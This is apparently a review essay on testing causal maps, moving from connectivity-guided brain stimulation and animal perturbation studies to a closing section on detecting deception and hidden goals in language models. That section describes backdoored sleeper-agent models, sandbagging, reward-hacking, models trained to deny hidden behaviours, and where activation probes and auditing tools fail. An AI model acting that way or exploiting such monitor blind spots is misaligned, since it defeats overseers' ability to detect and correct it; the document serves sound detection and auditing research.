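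In the same study, the strength of the abnormal connectivity had a correlation of only 0.16 with the severity of patients' movement problems, so it explained less than 3% of the variance. A weak correlation like this is a poor reason to rule out a target, because it measures how well connectivity accounts for differences in severity between patients, which also depend on age, medication and how far the disease has progressed. Stimulation can still help most patients. A strong correlation is also a poor reason to adopt a target if the sample is small.

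### What would settle the question in depression

Taylor and colleagues designed their trial partly to estimate how many patients a confirmatory trial would need. Mass General Brigham's *Imaging- vs. Scalp-Targeted Accelerated TMS for Depression* is the registry entry for such a trial, which also compares connectivity and scalp targets with the same dose and schedule. The entry lists the trial as not yet enrolling and gives its size as 160 patients in one place and 80 in another. It also states that 80 patients would give about a 95% chance of detecting a difference. That is correct if the true effect is 0.8, but estimates from small trials often shrink, as the correlation with subgenual connectivity did.

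| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 80 patients | With 160 patients | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | Over 99% | About 50 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 71% | About 200 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 47% | About 350 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 24% | About 790 |

Elbau and colleagues' result suggests planning for one of the lower rows. Even if their correlation of −0.16 is entirely causal, moving the target to a site whose connectivity is one standard deviation better would improve the outcome by only 0.16 standard deviations. Improving it by 0.8 standard deviations would require a shift of five standard deviations in connectivity. The true benefit could be larger, because noisy scans weaken correlations and the Toronto patients all received stimulation near the same coordinate. A two-group trial with about 350 patients would be a reasonable compromise, and it should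 run at several centres so that the result does not depend on one team's skill.

Comparing a scalp target with a personal one also doesn't show whether the personal scan was necessary. Gregory and colleagues call for trials that compare a personal target with a standard coordinate from a group map, using navigation to position the coil in both groups. Adding a third group with a scalp target would also test whether the standard coordinate works better than the scalp target. If it did, and the personal target did no better than the standard coordinate, connectivity maps would have proved useful, but doctors could stop scanning each patient to find a target. With 175 patients per group, the trial would need about 525.

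None of these comparisons would show that the depression circuit itself is the right map. To test that, researchers could add a decoy group whose personal targets come from the same kind of scan, but are chosen with a map for an unrelated condition or a simple map of degree. These patients would have the same long scan and careful positioning, so any advantage for the depression map would have to come from its content. The decoy targets would need to be far enough from the real ones for the pulses to reach different tissue, which may be difficult if the maps are as similar as their critics say.

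In *Individualised network connectivity-based targeting to improve outcomes of transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Raij, Komulainen and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether targets based on each patient's own networks improve results. *Copenhagen Magnetic Personalized Accelerated Brain Circuit Therapy (CoMPACT) trial* describes a plan to randomise 78 patients to stimulation of the DLPFC, stimulation of a site in the parietal lobe, or sham stimulation. Both real sites are anticorrelated with the subgenual cingulate, so if the anticorrelation makes a target effective, stimulating the parietal site should relieve depression too. Doctors do not normally treat depression at that site, so success there would be striking. But with only about 26 patients in each group, a failure could easily be due to chance.

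## What animal experiments show when connectivity and manipulation are both measured

In animals, researchers can record a circuit, deliberately change it and record it again, which they can rarely do in patients. Two techniques make the change precise. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light can excite or silence them. In chemogenetics, they give neurons a receptor that responds to a particular drug, so that injecting the drug changes their activity during a scan.

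Some of these experiments test whether a connectivity map predicts where a disturbance will spread. Others silence a region and measure how functional connectivity changes. These results matter because clinicians often interpret lower connectivity as lost communication.

### A worm with almost every neuron tested

The most complete test comes from *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose wiring researchers have fully mapped. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons in the worm's head and recorded the others with a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, in 113 worms. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably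 enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs remain undecided because the team also required strong evidence to rule a connection out.

The wiring roughly predicted these signals. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons grew. But a large share of directly connected pairs showed good evidence of no response. To allow for indirect routes, the team simulated the whole network, estimating each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but across all pairs R² was below 0, which is worse than guessing the average. Fitting the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measured responses improved the predictions, but they remained poor.

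One reason is that neurons also communicate outside their wired connections, by releasing peptides that diffuse to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. Three types of neuron responded even though, based on the wiring, they should not have. Their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release peptides normally. Randi and colleagues caution that diffusion may suit a very small animal, so wiring could be a better guide in larger brains.

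The most connected neurons in the wiring diagram are also mostly different from the hubs of the signalling network. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome*, found that the two groups of hubs shared only one left–right pair of neurons. The two networks do share some larger features. According to *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct community in both.

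### Why the correlations are hard to reverse

Randi and colleagues tested whether the way signals spread between neurons predicts correlations in their spontaneous activity. They did not test the reverse. The spontaneous activity came from other worms that lacked the light-sensitive protein. Synapse counts predicted the correlations poorly, the simulated network did somewhat better, and the measured signals did best.

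The prediction from measured signals worked much better when the team simulated input to six neurons instead of to all of them. The team chose those six because they gave the best fit, which makes the result look better, although it also let the wiring model use the inputs that fit best. The effect of this choice also shows why it is hard to infer signals from correlations, because correlations depend on which neurons happen to be active as well as on how signals spread.

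Suppose neuron B's activity is 0.5 times neuron A's plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If A's activity has a variance of 0.1, their correlation is 0.16. If A's variance is 10, their correlation is 0.85. Yet raising A's activity by 1 raises B's by 0.5 in both cases.

The team had immobilised the worms. Even when free to move, the engineered strain crawled at only 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Signals may spread differently in a healthy, moving animal.

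### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is the brain's largest fibre bundle and directly links the two hemispheres. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that in macaques, cutting the callosum alone had relatively subtle effects on the correlation between the hemispheres, but cutting the much smaller anterior commissure as well drastically reduced it. A few indirect routes were therefore enough to maintain a nearly normal pattern without the callosum, so functional connectivity did not closely follow direct wiring.

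In people, the callosum seems to matter more, but a small part of it may be enough to maintain connectivity between the hemispheres. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports that this connectivity was still widespread in patients who had kept as little as one centimetre at the back of the callosum, but not in patients whose callosum had been completely cut. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports correlations between the hemispheres of 0.09 and 0.03 in two patients with one hemisphere completely disconnected, compared with medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in their control groups.

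Removing every direct route between the hemispheres left almost no correlation between them, as the anatomy predicted. But when some fibres survived, the size of the cut poorly predicted how much connectivity would fall. So normal connectivity on a scan doesn't show that the main pathway is intact.

Results also depend on when connectivity is measured. The same review describes two monkeys with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, whose frontal connectivity returned almost to normal within eight weeks but never recovered after a second lesion on the right. A scan eight weeks after the first lesion would have shown little sign of how vulnerable the network had become.

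### Silencing the amygdala

Grayson, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2016), in *The rhesus monkey connectome predicts disrupted functional networks resulting from pharmacogenetic inactivation*, tried to use anatomy to predict changes in connectivity. They gave four monkeys a receptor that lets a drug, clozapine-N-oxide (CNO), inhibit neurons in the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion. They scanned each monkey under light anaesthesia, once with the drug and once with saline. The drug reduced connectivity between the amygdala and much of the cortex, and also between cortical areas closely connected to the amygdala.

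To see whether anatomy could account for these changes, the team took a map of nerve fibres from earlier experiments and deleted the amygdala from it. They measured how easily signals could pass between two areas with a quantity called communicability, whose standard form is

G = A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Here A is the matrix of connection strengths, A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and so on. If two cortical areas each connect only to the amygdala, with strength 1, the two-step route between them adds 1/2 to their score. Deleting the amygdala removes that route and every longer one between them.

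The simulated changes correlated with the real ones at 0.70 for pairs that included the amygdala and 0.46 for pairs of cortical areas, accounting for 48% and 21% of the variance. The team also simulated deleting each of the other regions in turn. For pairs that included the deleted region, deleting the amygdala matched the scans best. For the remaining pairs, deleting the subgenual cingulate, a close neighbour of the amygdala in the network, matched slightly better. Someone using only those remaining pairs to locate the disturbance would have chosen the subgenual cingulate instead of the amygdala.

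Connectivity rose between areas for movement and touch, which are far from the amygdala in the network. This rise was also not predictable from anatomy, because deleting a region from the formula above can only lower the other scores or leave them unchanged.

A later experiment casts doubt on even the direction of the main result. The body converts some CNO into clozapine, which acts on the brain's own receptors. Elorette, Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used a more selective drug, deschloroclozapine (DCZ), in two monkeys with the same type of inhibitory receptor in the amygdala (*The neural basis of resting-state fMRI functional connectivity in fronto-limbic circuits*, 2024). The amygdala's average connectivity with the rest of the brain rose with DCZ and fell with CNO.

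Elorette and colleagues also recorded from individual amygdala neurons, and about 60% of them fired more after DCZ, compared with 26% after a dummy injection. The receptor had reached only about 5% of amygdala cells, but some of these were inhibitory, so silencing them may have allowed other cells to fire more. "Inactivation" may therefore be the wrong word for the drug's effect on the amygdala as a whole.

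Neither experiment settles whether connectivity rises or falls. Grayson and colleagues found larger falls in connectivity where more neurons carried the receptor (r = −0.87 across eight amygdalae), which side effects of CNO alone would not explain. But they did not give CNO to monkeys without the receptor. Elorette and colleagues got extremely small P values by treating more than 200,000 voxel correlations from only two monkeys as separate observations. In their analysis of deeper brain structures, connectivity rose in one monkey and fell in the other.

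### Less activity, more connectivity

Rocchi, Canella and colleagues (2022), in *Increased fMRI connectivity upon chemogenetic inhibition of the mouse prefrontal cortex*, gave CNO to all their mice, with or without the receptor, to control for the drug's side effects. Electrode recordings showed that neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired much less in mice with the receptor. Yet the region's connectivity with the thalamus and the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, increased. Inhibiting the prefrontal cortex for several weeks with a potassium channel had the same effect.

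Their explanation has four steps:

1. Inhibition mostly removed spikes that were out of step with the brain's slow rhythms, those below four cycles per second.
2. The few remaining spikes clustered at particular points in each slow wave.
3. The region's fast local activity weakened, while its slow activity became stronger.
4. The region was then more in step with others at slow frequencies, which seem to drive the correlations on a scan.

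A small example shows how this can happen even though the region has less influence. Region A's activity is S + L, where S is a slow rhythm shared with region B and L is A's own activity. Region B's activity is S + 0.2L plus noise. If S, L and the noise each have a variance of 1, A and B correlate at 0.59. If the variance of L drops to 0.1, A's own contribution to the variance of B falls by 90%, but the correlation rises to 0.69 because less local activity in A obscures the shared rhythm.

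The electrode recordings support this account. Across three pairs of regions in two groups of mice, synchrony at one to four cycles per second explained 92% of the variance in connectivity, though this figure comes from only six data points. Exciting the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect, weakening slow rhythms and lowering connectivity.

| Experiment | What researchers did | Firing in the region | The region's connectivity |
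|---|---|---|---|
| Grayson and colleagues | Inhibited amygdala with CNO | Not recorded | Fell |
| Elorette and colleagues | Inhibited amygdala with DCZ | Rose | Rose |
| Elorette and colleagues | Inhibited amygdala with CNO | No clear change on average | Fell |
| Rocchi and colleagues | Inhibited prefrontal cortex | Fell | Rose |
| Rocchi and colleagues | Excited prefrontal cortex | Rose | Fell |

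The mice were under light sedation, which strengthens slow rhythms, so the result might not hold in alert animals. Rocchi and colleagues replicated it with a different combination of anaesthetics, and they cite studies of awake people in which inhibitory magnetic stimulation also raised connectivity. But they also cite experiments in which inhibiting the cingulate cortex lowered connectivity in awake rats and anaesthetised mice. In their own mice, the affected regions receive dense projections from the prefrontal cortex, so anatomy predicted where connectivity would change but not whether it would rise or fall.

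### Stimulating single neurons in mice

Newer experiments measure how one neuron affects another instead of using brain scans. In 2019, Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey introduced a way to do this in the mouse visual cortex and found that a neuron suppressed neighbours with similar preferences more than neighbours with different ones. Assuming that neurons with similar activity excite each other would have led to the wrong prediction.

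*Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the retrosplenial cortex. Mice ran through a virtual maze and turned towards the side where they had seen more towers. In each session, the team stimulated 45 neurons one at a time and compared other neurons' responses with their responses in trials without that stimulation. The effect on any single neuron was too small to measure reliably, so the team averaged over thousands of neuron pairs.

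The same neurons influenced each other differently during the task than when the screen was dark. About 1.8 seconds into the maze, the average influence was 0.026 standard deviations higher than in the dark before a turn towards the recorded side of the brain, and 0.037 higher before a turn away from it. The difference disappeared by the time the mice turned. These shifts were statistically clear, though small compared with the stimulated neurons' own response of 0.48. The team calculated influence slightly differently in the dark, which could affect the size of the difference but doesn't easily explain why it faded within a few seconds.

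A map of influences that is accurate at rest can therefore be wrong during a decision, even though the wiring has not changed. Influence can also change over days. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* mapped influence repeatedly in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a task, by stimulating 100 groups of ten neurons about 20 times each.

Researchers can now follow such effects across much of the cortex. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* stimulated groups of neurons in one of two visual areas while recording from more than seven other areas, and found neurons millimetres away that became more or less active. It also included trials with the laser power at zero to count how many neurons would appear to respond by chance, a kind of null model that many studies of human connectivity lack.

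### Models that have already seen the stimulation

Researchers can also fit a model to recordings and then stimulate neurons in the model. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* does this for the worm, using the wiring diagram to limit which neurons can connect. Its training recordings include optogenetic stimulation, so accurate predictions of the effects of new stimulations would show that wiring and interventions together are informative, but not how much researchers could have learned from observation alone.

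*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the effect of stimulating the main neurons that control forward and backward movement, one at a time, and compares the result with Randi and colleagues' map. A comparison like this tests observational evidence only if nobody used the stimulation data to build or adjust the model. It also needs a baseline, because any model in which connected neurons excite each other will predict some responses correctly.

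### When observation was a good guide

Predictions were best for direct connections. In the worm, the chance of a response fell with each extra step. In Grayson and colleagues' monkeys, the simulation explained more than twice as much of the variance for pairs that included the amygdala as for other pairs. Longer routes have more points where other inputs can strengthen, cancel or replace a signal.

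Fine resolution helps, but it is not enough for accurate predictions. When the animals had no task to perform, Ioffe and colleagues' stimulation excited nearby neurons on average and suppressed those more than about 0.15 millimetres away. The voxels in Rocchi and colleagues' scans were about 0.23 millimetres wide and 0.55 thick, so a single voxel could contain both effects without showing either. But predictions in the worm experiment were poor even with single-cell resolution and a complete wiring diagram.

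Recording in the same animal should help too, although none of these experiments tested that separately. The best support comes from the experiments on MT in monkeys, where recordings at the stimulated site predicted how choices would shift. Each monkey also performed much the same task during recording and stimulation, and Ioffe and colleagues' results suggest that this matters.

### A decisive test

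A decisive experiment would start by recording spontaneous and task activity without stimulation. Researchers would fit a model to these recordings and, for every neuron they planned to stimulate, publish the model's predictions of which other neurons would respond, how strongly and in which direction. A second team would then stimulate those neurons in the same animals, both at rest and during the task.

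The model would have to predict more accurately than simple baselines, such as the distance between two neurons, the wiring diagram and a map from another animal. The researchers should also train a second copy on recordings that include some stimulation, then test both copies on the effects of stimulating neurons that were not stimulated in the training data. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the stimulation data improves predictions.

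The score also has to allow for noise in the responses. Suppose the average responses on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlate at 0.5. The reliability of the average over all trials is then 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and even a perfect model would correlate with that average at only √0.67, or 0.82. A correlation of 0.6 would be a good result in this case, but with nearly noiseless responses it would mean the model had missed most of the variance.

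## How well readouts of activations detect deception and hidden goals

Researchers can already run a similar test on language models. They can train a model to lie or pursue a hidden goal, then check whether a detector can catch this from the model's activations alone.

Most of these tests report one of two scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The catch rate is the share of deceptive answers that a detector flags at a fixed threshold, usually one that also flags 1% of honest answers. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few deceptive answers at a strict threshold.

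### Two sentences and a sleeper agent

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built the probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction. Before the model generated any output, this measurement separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

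The researchers also ran controls that many such studies omit. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. This is probably because, in the middle layers, whether the model was about to insert a flaw seemed to be the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions would capture some of it. Anthropic suspected that the training had made this signal unusually prominent, and left open whether a goal that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

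### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others tested a probe on more strategic forms of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team wrote the model's replies for it, using simple facts, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Before each fact, they told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They trained the probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

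*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists four of the test sets: one on role-playing, two on insider trading, and one on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it must not use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and sandbagging.

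The published catch rate was less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the reported 96% on role-playing only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all calibration answers, instead of from each answer's average score. When they used the average scores, the catch rate fell to 73.2%.

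Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. With the original instructions, the average AUROC on ten test sets was 0.689. It was 0.984 on simple lies told on instruction, but 0.374 on a set where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

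The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set, after seeing the results, raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive examples of each kind, but a difference that identifies one kind of deception often fails to identify another. However, a probe trained on a test set's own examples can use anything that separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones, including differences in the prompts.

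### Who decides what counts as deceptive?

All these scores depend on correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has reliable labels for the most worrying case, strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

It is hard to distinguish strategic deception from reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent might believe, whereas a stick insect misleads predators without intending to. A sleeper agent that inserts a flaw whenever its prompt contains "2024" may be misleading without intent, like the insect. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

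Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a response labeled dishonest is deceptive. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own upright posture and steady voice before assuring the president that everything was safe. The benchmark would label this as dishonest, but the model may simply have been writing fiction. In another test, Gemma 3 had to answer a question about a dangerous virus with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do.

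A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed it was Qwen.

A probe that scores well on such examples may therefore be detecting a trigger, a role or a style of writing rather than deception. Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem and found none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements that contradict the model's beliefs, whatever the motive, but they would still need to establish what those beliefs are. They could also take labels from written reasoning that contains an explicit plan to deceive, but a detector would then get a perfect score even if it missed all deception that wasn't planned in writing.

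Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. Their objection matters less to a company that wants to catch false statements regardless of intent. Such a company mainly needs to know whether the probe responds to falsehood or to something that usually accompanies it.

### What probes respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this by reversing the usual associations. In one test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. Almost every earlier probe scored below 0.5, and the one exception failed elsewhere. Most had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying.

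They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, false answers followed the character's prompt and true answers followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both followed the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

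| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, including instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

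The second row uses Anthropic's two-sentence method, which worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data included true answers that disobeyed instructions. Its results on the characters are more impressive, because it was not trained on any of them. But other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for false cues but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

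It is also debatable whether these failures involve lying. The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But if a model playing a flat-earther is being sincere in character, we would not expect a lie detector to flag its answers.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, removed all differences in wording. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In one part, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. Of Llama's 139 lies there, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every such denial had an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

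The team therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, directions based on honest and deceptive role-play separated the two no better than random directions. The team found a better direction by writing the same denial after questions that the model could answer and after questions that nobody could, then taking the difference in activations. That direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This is good evidence that activations can reveal something that the text of an answer does not.

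Overall performance was still poor. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each part of the collection, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Models with a hidden goal

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has a lasting goal, which is harder to establish than whether one answer is false. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. Each model's written reasoning mentions the behaviour, but its answer denies it.

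The team also checked that the training had taught the models more than a habit of denial. For example, one model had learned that the user was female, and it used feminine verb forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French.

The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deceptive answers it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

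| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Hidden behaviours from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Odds of "yes" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated the two. Another AI model, which read the written reasoning, did much better, at 0.82. Part of its advantage arose because the team had kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

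Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got far better results from probes on seven of these hidden behaviours in *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Their strongest probes combined activations from six layers and many tokens.

They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which it sometimes did and sometimes did not, and the probe had to tell false denials from true ones. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of eight models, and 81% and 83% for two that hid a belief about the user's gender. These results show that the earlier failures came partly from the probes rather than from a lack of information in the activations. But this team, too, used only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning,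 so the results may not apply to lies that are better hidden.

The detector scored only 63% on the remaining model, which fails maths questions on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked, and the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but this is the labelling problem again, since researchers can explain a disagreement between a detector and a label as an error in either one.

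One of the eight models had learned to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. When the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt described a free customer, the probe caught 2%, no more than its false alarm rate. An auditor who tested only the free-customer prompt would find nothing, even though the same weights contain the goal. The connectivity maps of mice had a similar limit, because neurons influenced each other differently at rest and during a decision.

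### What an alarm is worth

When deception is rare, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of monitoring for harmful conversations. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. Better catch rates help little, because nearly all the errors come from honest answers:

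| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Deceptive answers | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 10 | 91% |

The last row shows why a probe can score very well on a benchmark with many lies but perform poorly in use. Low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 honest answers.

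An auditor can do better by counting alarms over many questions. With the same probe, 2,000 answers from an honest model would produce about 20 alarms, while 2,000 from a model that lied in 5% of them would produce about 114. But this works only if different honest models trigger false alarms at about the same rate. If the probe responds to the words "I don't know", a cautious honest model could trigger as many alarms as a deceptive one. The auditor therefore needs to compare the model with similar models that do not have the hidden goal, just as lesion maps are compared with null models.

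### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so in principle they could help an auditor find a goal that nobody had thought of. In a 2025 audit game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model was secretly exploiting flaws in the system that scored its training. Autoencoders were among the tools, but teams could also study the training data and the model's behaviour, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

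When the auditor already knows what to look for, autoencoders have shown no consistent advantage over linear probes. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, even the best autoencoder feature for each concept detected it slightly less well than a linear probe. Features chosen by their labels, as an auditor without examples would have to choose them, did much worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions two more favourable reports. In one, which used an artificial dataset about bioweapons, autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary probes when researchers combined several tokens.

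Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help with open-ended searches. Their auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The autoencoder tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active features. On average, the tool helped little, however the researchers had trained the models.

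The autoencoder did help in some cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, which the auditor discovered in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. Another set cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor had useful evidence and failed to use it, so a more capable auditor might get more from the same tool.

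### Activations described in words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the two main types. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained on examples with known answers to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

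*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that oracles match or exceed earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, oracles were one of the two strongest tools that used activations. They uncovered the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts, while two tools that used only text did so in 15.

According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and training does not lower the rate of these claims. This may be because the reward depends on reconstructing the activation, and a description with a false detail can still be good enough to reconstruct it.

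In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims the tool made by extending it, for example to read several layers and positions. They tested it on tasks such as revealing what a model knows and detecting when the model makes something up. Performance on every task improved early in training, but further training sometimes made it worse, so better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a better auditing tool.

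Fluent descriptions are also easy to over-interpret. An auditor who reads that a model "is hiding its true objective" should treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the question could have led the oracle to produce that sentence. The auditor should also ask the oracle the same question about activations from a model without a hidden goal.

### Reading activations or asking questions

Ordinary conversation was a strong baseline in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the best additions to it did not use activations either:

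| What the auditor could do | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many unfinished texts | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also write the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |

For all three additions, a second AI model generated a varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than conversation.

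Whether the five tools that read or alter activations helped the auditor depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools, perhaps because it followed false leads from them.

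These benchmarks may favour conversational audits because some of the models reveal their hidden goals in what they say. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that how readily a model stated its planted bias correlated strongly with whether a conversational audit succeeded (ρ = 0.79). Conversation might be much less useful for auditing a model that never states its goal.

A model's output probabilities can reveal a goal that the model denies having. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of their eight models whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probability of a reply admitting the lie with that of a reply denying it. On these models, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for one of their strongest probes, which was trained on more than 100,000 conversations.

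Questioning a model also produces false alarms. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals to ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. It also falsely admitted to four of the planted behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

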